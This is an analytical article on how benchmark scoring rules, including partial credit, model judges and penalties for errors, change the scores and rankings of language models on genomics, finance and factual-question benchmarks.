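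The table probably compares GenomAgent under the new rule with GeneGPT under the old one, although re-marking GeneGPT's answers could have left its scores unchanged if the new rule rewarded only positions very close to the key. The paper attributes the gain on alignment to "multi-source retrieval and adaptive partial scoring". A scoring rule cannot make an answer more accurate, so this implies that some of the gain comes from the marking. The developers also acknowledge that they did not run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its effect.

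The doubt applies only to alignment, which covers two of the nine tasks. GenomAgent averages 0.93 overall and GeneGPT 0.83, and the alignment tasks contribute about 0.04 of that 0.10 difference (0.19 × 2/9). Without any gain on alignment, GenomAgent would still average 0.89.

### A full mark for the chromosome

Shang and colleagues chose the simplest fix, which was to make the chromosome alone the reference answer for human alignment in the 2025 version of GeneTuring. A response scores 1 if it names that chromosome and 0 otherwise. The questions are worded as before, so a system may still add a position, but the position does not affect its score. The full version of GeneGPT scored 91%, and SeqSnap scored 92%.

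More than the marking changed between GeneGPT's 0.44 in 2023 and its later 91%. The task now had 100 questions instead of 50, and Shang and colleagues asked the system each question three times and marked the responses by hand. GeneGPT also ran on GPT-3.5 instead of Codex. At least one DNA region appears to have carried over from the old questions. The example for the sequence retrieval task, which uses the same regions as the alignment task, is chr8:7081648-7081782, a location from the 2023 answer key.

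GeneGPT's Turbo variant is a closer comparison because it also used GPT-3.5. It scored 0.42 under the half-mark rule, or 21 points on 50 questions, so it named the right chromosome at most 42 times (84%). With so few questions, chance alone could explain the difference between 84% and 91%. If the Turbo variant, like the other GeneGPT systems, earned few or no full marks for exact positions, most of the increase from 0.42 to 0.91 comes from doubling the mark for a correct chromosome.

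The new marking also changes which tasks look difficult for GeneGPT. Under the half-mark rule, GeneGPT scored lowest on human alignment out of nine tasks, and *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* calls alignment its most challenging area. Under the 2025 marking, GeneGPT does better on human alignment (91%) than on naming the species (84%).

Among the systems that answered directly, without writing code for someone to run, only GeneGPT and SeqSnap could do the task under the new marking. The others scored close to zero or responded that they could not answer. The one-point difference between GeneGPT and SeqSnap is too small to rank them, and neither system's score measures how many of the positions it gave were correct in any assembly.

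### What a fair comparison would need

The published averages appear to show steady progress on the same nine tasks, from 0.83 to 0.98. OpenBioLLM, a multi-agent system, belongs in this series because Chen and colleagues kept the half-mark rule. The last column of the table estimates what each system would average if a correct chromosome earned a full mark.

| System | Marking of human alignment | Score on human alignment | Published average | Estimated average with a full mark for the chromosome |
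|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneGPT, slim prompt | Half mark for the chromosome | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| OpenBioLLM, best version | Half mark for the chromosome | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GenomAgent | Similarity of positions | At least about 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Nano Bio-Agents, best model | New answer key | At least 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The estimates for GeneGPT and OpenBioLLM count each half mark as a full mark. The estimates for the other two systems are ranges, because neither paper states how many chromosomes were correct. These ranges assume that a response with the wrong chromosome earned nothing. The order of the four systems does not change, but the gap between OpenBioLLM and GenomAgent shrinks from 8 points to between 3 and 6.

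These estimates adjust only one task. Nano Bio-Agents still has the advantage of corrected answers and nine fewer questions, and the systems use different language models. In a fair comparison, every system would answer the same questions, with the same exclusions, and be marked against one key that states which assembly it uses. Correct chromosomes and exact positions would also be reported separately, to show whether a new system found more sequences or only gave their positions in the expected numbering.

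Researchers could do part of this by re-scoring stored responses under a different rule or key. Chen and colleagues checked their own grader using GeneGPT's original responses, which Jin and colleagues had released. Shang and colleagues have published their questions, responses and marks. The most useful missing figures are GeneGPT's score under GenomAgent's similarity rule and GenomAgent's score under the half-mark rule. If GenomAgent's developers kept its responses, they could calculate both without running a model again.

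Re-scoring can't remove the effect of different language models. Removing it would require new runs with the same model in each system, and several runs of each to measure chance variation. The new runs would also have to prevent the systems from looking up the answers. Hong and Trejo Banos told models not to search the web when answering without tools, because GeneGPT's public code contains the exact questions and answers. OpenBioLLM includes an agent that searches the web. Chen and colleagues found that searching for a DNA sequence returned little of use, but a more capable agent might find the answer file.

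## When does partial credit put the wrong model first?

Re-scoring the same answers under a different rule can change which of two models scores higher, which is called a rank reversal. The right order depends on how much an incomplete answer is worth to the people who use the ranking, so a reversal alone does not show which order is right. Partial credit puts the wrong model first when the credit for incomplete answers differs from that worth by enough to change the order.

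### The condition for a rank reversal

Let *f* and *h* again be the shares of items with full and partial marks, and let *w* be the size of the partial mark, or its weight. The score is

score = *f* + *wh*.

A half-mark rule sets *w* to 0.5. Two systems, A and B, tie when fA + *w* × hA equals fB + *w* × hB. Solving for *w* gives the weight at which they swap places:

w* = (fA − fB)/(hB − hA).

If w* lies between 0 and 1, the system with more full marks leads at weights below w*, and the other system leads at weights above it. If w* lies outside that range, the same system leads at every weight between 0 and 1.

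Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions fully and 10 partly, while model B answers 40 fully and 35 partly. The two models tie when each partly answered question earns w* = (0.50 − 0.40)/(0.35 − 0.10) = 0.40 of full credit.

| Weight of a partial answer | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.488 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.575 | B |
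| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |

Each system's score is a straight line in *w*, and two straight lines cross at most once. So if the same system leads both when partial answers get no credit and when they get full credit, it leads at every weight in between.

Giving partial answers half credit instead of none changes the gap between two systems' scores by half the difference in their shares of partial answers. A lead of 0.10 under strict marking can therefore disappear only if the trailing system's share of partial answers is at least 20 percentage points higher. The ranking is most likely to change when the strict scores are close or the systems' shares of partial answers differ widely.

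Rules with several levels of partial credit need more than one *h*. Nguyen and colleagues found, for instance, that under Vietnam's examination scheme the same accuracy on single statements could yield from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question.

### A ceiling that every system shares

If *f* is zero for every system, the score is *wh*, and the systems rank in the same order for any weight *w* above zero. A ceiling that applies to every item and every system therefore doesn't change their order within the task. This was almost the case on GeneTuring's alignment task under the half-mark rule, where *f* was close to zero for every system.

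The order can change if the ceiling applies to only one system. A new system might search the hg38 assembly directly but have requests fail so often that it locates only 30 of the 50 sequences, all at the exact position in the key. It would score 0.60. An older system that names the right chromosome for 47 sequences, but gives positions from other assemblies, would score 0.47. The two would tie if the chromosome alone earned w* = 0.60/0.94, or about 0.64, of a mark, so the half mark puts the new system first and a full mark would put the older one first. The half-mark order suits a laboratory that needs hg38 coordinates, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which language model operates a search tool more reliably. No published result under the 2023 rule fits this pattern, but a system with better tools could easily produce it.

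Averaging over several tasks can change the order even if no system escapes. Suppose A's total score on the other tasks is *D* higher than B's, and B's share of right chromosomes is *d* higher than A's. B has the higher average only if *wd* is greater than *D*, so the systems swap places at *w*\* = *D*/*d*.

### A lead of half a question

Chen and colleagues' results for OpenBioLLM come very close to such a reversal. One version uses 14-billion-parameter models for all its agents and averages 0.849 over nine GeneTuring tasks, while another uses 32-billion-parameter models throughout and averages 0.848. The larger version did better on gene aliases and protein-coding genes, and the smaller one did better on gene–disease links and identifying a sequence's species. On the eight tasks other than human alignment, the smaller version is 0.02 ahead in total.

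| | 14B agents | 32B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the eight other tasks | 7.17 | 7.15 |
| Human alignment, half mark for the chromosome | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Total over nine tasks (average) | 7.64 (0.849) | 7.63 (0.848) |
| Human alignment, full mark for the chromosome | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Total over nine tasks (average) | 8.11 (0.901) | 8.11 (0.901) |

With full credit for the right chromosome, the two versions tie. In the notation above, *D* and *d* are both 0.02 and w* is 1. If the larger version had gotten one more chromosome right, it would have been ahead under the lenient rule.

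Chen and colleagues don't report the figures in the last two rows, which are recalculated from rounded scores. Rounding mainly affects the gene–disease score, which averages shares of genes found, so either version could actually be ahead by less than 0.001. The recalculation also assumes that neither version earned a full mark on alignment, which the paper doesn't state for these two.

Chen and colleagues take the two averages as evidence that larger tool agents bring no further benefit. The smaller version's published lead of 0.01 in total is half a question out of 450, too little to show that it is better. The tie under full credit also supports the reading that the two are about equally good on these tasks. The version that the paper recommends, with 32-billion-parameter models in control and 14-billion-parameter tool agents, ranks last of the three under both rules.

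The same table may contain a real reversal further down. GeneGPT with its full prompt averages 0.804, and the smallest version of OpenBioLLM averages 0.799. With full credit for the chromosome, GeneGPT's total would be at most 7.68, while OpenBioLLM's printed task scores would give it 7.70 and put it ahead. But those task scores average 0.803, not the printed 0.799, so the table contains an error. If the printed average is correct, OpenBioLLM's total would be only 7.66 and it would not overtake GeneGPT.

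### Different rules for different systems

The formula assumes that partial answers get the same weight for both systems. If graders are more lenient with one system, that system can score higher even when its answers are no better. For example, two systems might give identical answers, half of them complete and a fifth partial. If one gets full credit for its partial answers and the other gets none, they score 0.70 and 0.50.

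Jin and colleagues report a comparison of this kind in GeneHop, a set of 150 questions they wrote to test whether GeneGPT could chain several database requests. One of its three tasks asks for the chromosome locations of the genes related to a disease. The reference answers use the standard notation for chromosome bands, in which 17q21.2 means chromosome 17, long arm (q), band 21, sub-band 2. The score is recall, the fraction of the reference locations that appear in the model's answer.

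The new Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, scored 0.71 on this task and GeneGPT scored 0.67. However, Jin and colleagues marked Bing's answers by hand and accepted partial matches, such as "17q21" where the key had "17q21.2". A program marked GeneGPT's answers and accepted only exact matches. An underspecified answer earned Bing full credit but would have earned GeneGPT none.

The difference of 0.04 equals two questions out of 50. If more than two questions' worth of Bing's credit came from partial matches, GeneGPT would lead under strict marking for both. The paper does not report how many partial matches there were. Lenient marking for both would probably not have put GeneGPT ahead, because 16 of its 18 errors on the task came from a wrong database, a wrong request or missing data. If the other two were near misses, accepting them would raise its score by at most 0.04, tying it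 with Bing.

The unequal marking favours Bing, the baseline, so it does not inflate the paper's claims for GeneGPT. It also can't change which model ranks first on GeneHop overall, because Bing scored zero on the other two tasks. Even a perfect score on disease locations would give Bing an average of 0.33, against GeneGPT's 0.50.

A milder version of the problem affects GeneTuring, where the people who marked Bing's answers may have accepted inexact matches. Bing beat both versions of GeneGPT on only one of the nine tasks, gene–disease links, by 0.84 to 0.76 and 0.66, and some of that lead could come from the marking. The overall averages, 0.44 for Bing and 0.83 for GeneGPT, are too far apart for the marking to change which ranks first.

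### Half credit for incomplete selections

The clearest example of half credit reversing the order of models is in an appendix to *INS-ActBench*, the benchmark of actuarial skill. Its case-analysis section has 1,149 questions about insurance companies, each based on documents that average 58,000 tokens. Every question has at least two correct options. For its main results, *INS-ActBench* counts an answer as right only if it selects all the correct options and no others. In the appendix, it scores the nine models again with half credit for an incomplete selection.

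Each incomplete selection adds half a mark, so a model's share of incomplete selections is twice the increase in its score. The last two columns below are calculated this way, assuming that a selection with a wrong option still earned nothing.

| Model | Exact match (%) | With half credit (%) | Incomplete selections (%) | No credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 16.0 | 27.7 |
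| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55.5 | 69.5 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6 | 62.1 | 35.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9 | 58.1 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.8 | 37.7 | 25.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 16.7 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 55.5 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 0.8 points under exact match, but Gemini-3.1-Pro leads by 5.2 points with half credit. Half credit also moves Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from eighth to sixth, past Qwen3-14B and Kimi-K2.6. The other models keep their relative order.

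The two leaders swap places when partial credit has a weight of only 0.8/(28.0 − 16.0), or about 0.07, so any reasonable amount of partial credit would put Gemini-3.1-Pro first. Its 5.2-point lead with half credit is also much harder to attribute to chance than GPT-5.5's 0.8-point lead without partial credit, which is about nine questions and could easily be chance.

Which model ranks first overall depends on how the benchmark marks incomplete selections and how it weights its three sections. The published total averages the sections and puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini-3.1-Pro by 72.9 to 72.7. With the half-credit scores for case analysis, Gemini-3.1-Pro would lead by 77.3 to 75.6. Even without partial credit, Gemini-3.1-Pro leads by 88.3 to 87.4 in the paper's alternative total, which weights every question equally.

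According to the paper, the models err on these cases more often by leaving out correct options than by selecting wrong ones. The recalculated shares clearly support this for only two of the nine models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. For three others, the two kinds of error are about equally common. GPT-5.5 gave more answers that earned nothing than incomplete ones, so half credit helps it least.

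The new order also calls for caution because the prompt told the models that any missing option would earn zero. Suppose a model's only uncertainty is about one option, to which it assigns probability *p* of being correct. Under exact match, it should select that option if *p* is above 1/2. Under half credit, selecting it earns *p* on average, while leaving it out earns 1 if the option is wrong and 0.5 if it is right, for an average of 1 − *p*/2. Selecting it is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 2/3. Models told about half credit should therefore leave out more doubtful options, and some might adapt better than others. Their scores could then differ from those obtained by re-scoring the recorded answers.

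Each order suits some purposes. An actuary who needs the complete list of valid statements has some reason to prefer exact match. If a colleague will check the answer for omissions, a selection with no false statements is very useful, and Gemini-3.1-Pro produced one on 83.5% of questions, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.5.

### String matching against a model judge

Changing a rule that marks each answer right or wrong can move models much further. Pall tested twelve older language models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about documents from India's securities regulator and central bank. The models read a passage and extract a rule, calculate a figure, put events in order or decide whether two passages contradict each other.

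Pall marked the same answers under three rules. The strict rule compares an answer's text and numbers with the key, allowing some variation in wording. The second rule uses phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to the twelve models, as the judge, except on the contradiction questions, which have a fixed yes or no answer. The third rule accepts any answer that either the strict rule or the judge accepts. None of the three gives partial credit, so this is evidence about scoring rules in general, not about partial credit itself.

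The strict ranking and the judge's ranking have a Spearman correlation of −0.273, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), so it does not show that the judge tends to reverse the strict order. With only twelve models, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, which is compatible with weak agreement between the rankings but not with strong agreement.

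DeepSeek-R1-Distill changed rank the most, moving from last under strict matching to joint first under the combined rule. The judge reviewed 99 of this model's answers that strict matching had rejected, and it accepted 93 of them.

Both strict matching and the combined rule fit the formula for partial credit if *f* is the share of answers that pass the strict rule and *h* is the share that only the judge accepts. Strict matching sets *w* to 0, and the combined rule sets it to 1. The last column of the table, recalculated from Pall's figures, shows the effect of giving half a mark to answers that only the judge accepts. The places in brackets count every model with a higher score, so some differ slightly from Pall's own ranks.

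| Model | Strict rule (%) | Judge alone (%) | Either (%) | Half mark if only the judge accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 (1st) | 89.7 (10th) | 96.6 (8th) | 93.1 (1st) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7 (3rd) | 88.7 (11th) | 98.0 (1st) | 90.9 (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 (10th) | 94.8 (1st) | 96.6 (8th) | 86.3 (11th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 (12th) | 92.4 (7th) | 98.0 (1st) | 86.6 (9th) |

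With half marks, the top five models under strict matching keep their places, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill rises only from twelfth to ninth. It would pass Gemini 2.5 Flash only if each additional accepted answer earned more than 59/65 (about 0.91) of a full mark. Here partial credit changes the ranking less than switching from one right-or-wrong rule to another.

The joint first place also means less than it seems to, because the combined rule puts all twelve models within 3.9 points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash is eighth but only six questions behind the leaders. Because the rule can only add marks, it also keeps every mistake the judge makes in a model's favour. Pall had a second judge review many of the rejected answers, then checked the disagreements by hand. Fourteen of the disagreements were about answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of those answers, and Pall rejected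 seven of the ten. This sample is small and includes only disputed cases, so it cannot give an error rate for all 93 acceptances, but some of them are probably wrong.

The judge's ranking is unreliable for another reason. Pall ran the judge with three instructions about rounding. Telling it to accept numbers within 1% of the key, instead of only exact matches, lowered the scores of eleven of the twelve models, although a looser rule should never lower a score. LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 94.3% to 88.7%. This suggests that the judge's verdicts vary with the wording of its instructions, so some of the disagreement between the rankings is noise in the judge.

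The strict ranking has weaknesses too. The models had different limits on answer length. When Pall reran eleven of them with the same limit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's strict score rose by 10.6 points, to about 86%, and no other model's score changed by more than 4.2 points. The test conditions therefore partly explain its original last place, although Pall could not identify the exact cause. Answer length did not predict the judge's corrections once Pall allowed for differences between tasks and models.

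### Rankings that stayed stable

Other benchmarks keep nearly the same order of models when the scoring rule changes. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 380 questions about the security of cryptographic devices. In 67 of these, the model has to judge whether a statement is true and justify its verdict. A wrong verdict earns zero, however good the justification. The team also tried giving half credit despite a wrong verdict, and marking the justification alone. These changes swapped only two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

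The formula helps explain this stability. The models' verdicts were right 88.5% of the time, so the zero for a wrong verdict affects only about eight answers per model. Overall scores range from 54.4% to 83.6%, so most models are too far apart for eight answers to reorder them. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving every question the same weight, and the top five again stayed in the same order.

*ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of real estate questions, also compares exact match with a model judge, but its results contrast with those of IndiaFinBench. For the four models compared, the two scores differ by at most 0.0031, and the order is the same. The closest two models are 0.028 apart, about nine times the largest change. The judge made some mistakes, such as rejecting correct lists in a different order and accepting a list where the question asked for a number, but these may partly cancel out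 in the totals. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is much larger than phi4-mini, and the questions require exact data from a database, which leaves less room for different wording.

Changing the weights of whole metrics can have a moderate effect on a ranking. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far a prompt can shift a model's register, or manner of speaking. It combines several metrics into one score and recalculates the ranking with other weights and combinations. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings by comparing pairs of models, stayed at or above 0.79, so at most about one pair in ten changed order. The same four models always filled the top four places, and the bottom two kept their order. Models in the middle, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude-Haiku-4.5 in fifth and sixth place, swapped under several of the alternatives.

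## How do factual question benchmarks treat answers that are right but not specific enough?

Most benchmarks of factual knowledge give no marks for an answer that is true but less precise than the answer key. Some count it as a mistake and others as a refusal to answer. This affects scores because many scoring rules penalize mistakes more than refusals. It also affects whether a model that can reliably give only the year of an event scores better by giving the year or by guessing a full date.

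### One birth date, several grades

Suppose a question asks for a person's date of birth, and the answer key is 4 August 1961. Three models answer "August 1961", "1961" and "the early 1960s", all of which are true.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, tests what models know without looking anything up. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when". The grader, a version of ChatGPT, ignores any detail in the answer key that the question did not ask for, so "1961" gets full marks on a question about the year even if the key gives a full date. The wording rule removes many underspecified questions, but a model can still give an underspecified answer when the question asks for the day.

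The grade for such an answer is unclear. Wei and colleagues define an answer as correct if it fully contains the key, incorrect if it contradicts the key, and "not attempted" if it does neither. By these definitions, all three birth dates are "not attempted". But one worked example in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The answer "Malia" is graded incorrect, while a response that names Malia and admits not knowing the other name is "not attempted". A grader that follows this example might mark a plain "1961" as incorrect. When the team checked a human trainer's answers, they also counted seven incomplete ones as wrong, such as one that gave only a year when the question asked for a month and year.

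"The early 1960s" is the vaguest of the three answers, but it may get a better grade than "1961". It resembles "around 100k", which the instructions classify as "not attempted" for a key of 120k because it neither confirms nor contradicts the key.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions. It fixed answer keys that gave dates more or less precisely than the question required. It kept the "Malia" example, so the grades for the three birth dates are as uncertain as before. But it changed the grade for answers that list alternatives without choosing one, such as "either 4 or 5 August 1961", from "incorrect" to "not attempted".

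When the answer is a number, SimpleQA requires it to match the answer key to the key's last significant figure, although one of its examples accepts a height of 1.75 m for 1.73 m. SimpleQA Verified instead states an acceptable range in the key. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities can usually be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. For a key of 8,282 UN volunteers, the range is 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 gets full credit even though it is wrong. "More than 8,000" is true but gets no credit. With the new ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, the equivalent of about 20 more correct answers.

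Other teams have moved the boundary between "incorrect" and "not attempted". *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, found the original grader too willing to label wrong answers "not attempted" and tightened the grader's instructions. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt that counts an "incomplete" answer as incorrect and reserves "not attempted" for answers too vague to make a factual claim. Under that wording, "1961" would normally be incorrect. SimpleQA scores from two papers can therefore fail to be strictly comparable even when the questions are the same.

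AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has a separate grade for partial answers. Models must answer its 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, without tools. An answer is partial if it is "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". For example, "25" is partial if the correct answer is 24.8. If the correct answer is a specific day in August 1961, "August 1961" fits this definition well and "1961" less well. "The early 1960s" is hardly "nearly complete", but it is not a refusal either.

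The examples in the grader's prompt make the boundary less clear. In one, the question asks for a three-part version number of the software library NumPy, and the correct answer is 1.5.0. The prompt marks "1.5" as incorrect but describes it as "correct but incomplete". Answers can also be too precise. "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the expected answer is 28 million, yet "100.2 million" is fully correct when the expected answer is 100 million.

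GRANOLA QA avoids this problem by storing several correct answers to each question, ordered from most to least precise. Yona and colleagues built a dataset of 12,452 questions this way, with an average of 2.9 answers each. They took an existing set of questions, looked up descriptions of the people and places involved in the public database Wikidata, and had a language model write the coarser answers. A program then finds the most precise stored answer that matches the response. Accuracy is 1 for a match at any level and 0 otherwise. A second score, informativeness, is

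informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the position of the matching answer in the list and λ sets how quickly the value falls. The most precise answer gets 1, and a response without a match gets 0. If the list for the birth date contains the day, the month and the year, "August 1961" and "1961" are both accurate but less informative. "The early 1960s" gets nothing unless someone has added the decade to the list.

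The table gives the most likely grades when the question asks for a full date.

| Instructions | "August 1961" | "1961" | "the early 1960s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and *SimpleQA Verified* | Not attempted or incorrect | Not attempted or incorrect | Not attempted |
| *Cortex*'s version of SimpleQA | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect or not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience | Partial | Partial or incorrect | Partial or incorrect |
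| GRANOLA QA (day, month and year stored) | Accurate, less informative | Accurate, least informative | No match |

### What the grades do to the scores

SimpleQA's main score is an F-score. It combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it equals

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

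An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator of F, and one marked "not attempted" adds 1. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions fully, gets 30 wrong, and gives only the year for the other 30. If the grader marks the year-only answers as incorrect, F is 80/200, or 0.40. If it marks them "not attempted", F is 80/170, or 0.47.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that answering raises a model's score on average whenever it is more than 50% sure. The formula implies a lower threshold. Replacing a "not attempted" with a guess that has probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the expected score rises if *p* is greater than F/2. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 55.6% on *SimpleQA Verified*, a guess raises the score on average if it has more than a 28% chance of being right.

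AA-Omniscience penalizes errors directly. With *p* now standing for the number of partial answers and *a* for the number of refusals, Jackson and colleagues calculate

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

They also report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of errors among all responses that were not correct. A partial answer has the same effect as a refusal in all three formulas, so the separate grade spares a less precise answer the penalty for errors but gives it no credit for what it gets right.

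A cautious model can gain a lot from this protection. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and left 10% partial or unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies about 59% correct answers and 5% errors, with more than a third partial or unanswered. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but ranks first because it makes far fewer errors.

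Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, an average over nine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes 10% of that index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. This combination can favour a partial answer over a correct one. A model with Fable 5.1's results on the 3,000 questions has about 2,040 correct answers, 660 errors and 300 partial answers or refusals. It contributes

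10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 660/960) = 8.36

points to the index. If it answered those 300 questions correctly and changed nothing else, its accuracy would rise to 78%. But the 660 errors would then be its only answers that were not correct, so its hallucination rate would be 100% and its contribution would fall to 7.80. The Omniscience Index does not have this flaw and would rise from 46 to 56.

### How much knowledge strict marking hides

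When Yona and colleagues gave credit for correct but less specific answers, the measured accuracy of two versions of Google's PaLM 2 rose by only about 5 points. The models rarely gave such answers and tended to give a full date or an exact place even when they were unlikely to get it right.

The increase was nearly 20 points when the models gave only as much detail as their knowledge supported. In one method, Decoding with Response Aggregation, a model answers the same question several times and then states what the answers have in common. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in separate attempts. These answers share only the year, so the aggregated answer is "1958", which is correct.

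This 20-point figure compares two ways of marking the aggregated answers. It does not compare aggregation with ordinary answering, but the results for the smaller PaLM 2 model can be used for that. The figures below are approximate, and those for exact answers were calculated by subtraction.

| Answers per 100 questions | Exact | Coarser but correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
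| Aggregated answers | 37 | 20 | 36 | 7 |

Aggregation prevented about 14 errors but lost about 8 exact answers. Ordinary answering leads 45 to 37 under strict marking, but aggregation leads 57 to 50 when coarser answers get full credit. By the formula for a rank reversal, the two methods tie when a coarser answer gets 8/15 of a mark, or about 0.53, so giving half a mark would leave them nearly level.

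Later work found much more hidden knowledge in some small models. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four models about the births and deaths of prominent people. Ministral 3 3B gave correct dates for 38% of the questions. When they cut its answers down to the year, 75% were correct. This 37-point gain is far larger than 5 points because the method recovers the correct year from a wrong full date, whereas GRANOLA QA gives credit only when the model itself stops at the year.

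The same experiment also shows that a model can reach high accuracy by giving vague answers. Reducing the answers of the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%. Ellinger and Groh also calculated a score that rewards precision and deducts a full point for an error. The century answers scored 3.4 out of 100 on that measure.

They then trained the models to choose their own level of precision. After training, 70% of Ministral's dates were correct, down from 75% with the fixed limit of a year, but its score rose from 15.0 to 29.6. Training can change what a model answers, how precisely it answers and how often it refuses, and the study does not separate these effects. The two other small models also did better than with a fixed limit, though one improved only slightly on dates. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, did worse. On questions about other kinds of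 facts, it often gave a wrong answer where it had refused before.

The idea also works in longer texts, where a refusal would discard everything. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) had models split their answers into single claims and replace the doubtful ones with vaguer versions. Across five models and two benchmarks, this gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting the doubtful claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on SimpleQA's questions, where less specific answers were more often true. SimpleQA's grading would reflect little of that improvement, since a true but vague answer is at best "not attempted".

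### The dispute over hedging

Yona and colleagues argue that a model should give a coarser answer when it is unsure of the details, and that strict marking underestimates what such a model knows. The main objection is that credit for vague answers rewards hedging, since a model that knows almost nothing could get marks by always answering "in the twentieth century" or "an author".

Both concerns depend on what a model gains by guessing. Suppose it is certain of the year and its best guess at the full date has probability *p* of being right. A right date earns 1, a wrong date loses *k*, and the year alone earns *w*. The full date is the better choice on average if

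*p* > (*w* + *k*)/(1 + *k*).

| Scoring rule | Mark for the year (*w*) | Penalty for an error (*k*) | Guess the full date if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half mark for the year | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Full mark for the year | 1 | 0 | never |
| Omniscience Index, year marked partial | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Omniscience Index, year marked incorrect | −1 | 1 | 0 |

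When a benchmark gives no credit for a less specific answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a model loses nothing by inventing a day and month. Most benchmarks still score this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. These studies do not show how much of the models' false precision this incentive to guess causes. Models may also give full dates because their training texts usually do.

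Giving half a mark for the year and deducting a mark for errors lead to the same decision about whether to guess a more precise date. However, the half-mark rule scores "1961" above "I don't know", while the Omniscience Index, which deducts a mark for errors, gives both answers zero. If the grader might mark "1961" as incorrect, a model scores better on the Index, on average, by answering "I don't know". Penalizing errors but not abstentions therefore discourages invented details but does not reward correct but less precise answers.

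A penalty for errors can cancel out what a model gains by attempting more questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But Claude Fable 5.1 also gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the two models' index scores were level.

Ellinger and Groh also found direct evidence for the concern about hedging. They compared their models with a baseline that gave only generic answers, such as "an author". They ranked any correct answer above a refusal or an error, and ranked the more precise answer higher if both were correct. The generic baseline won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training. The models' frequent errors explain much of this, because under this rule a correct generic answer beats any incorrect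 one.

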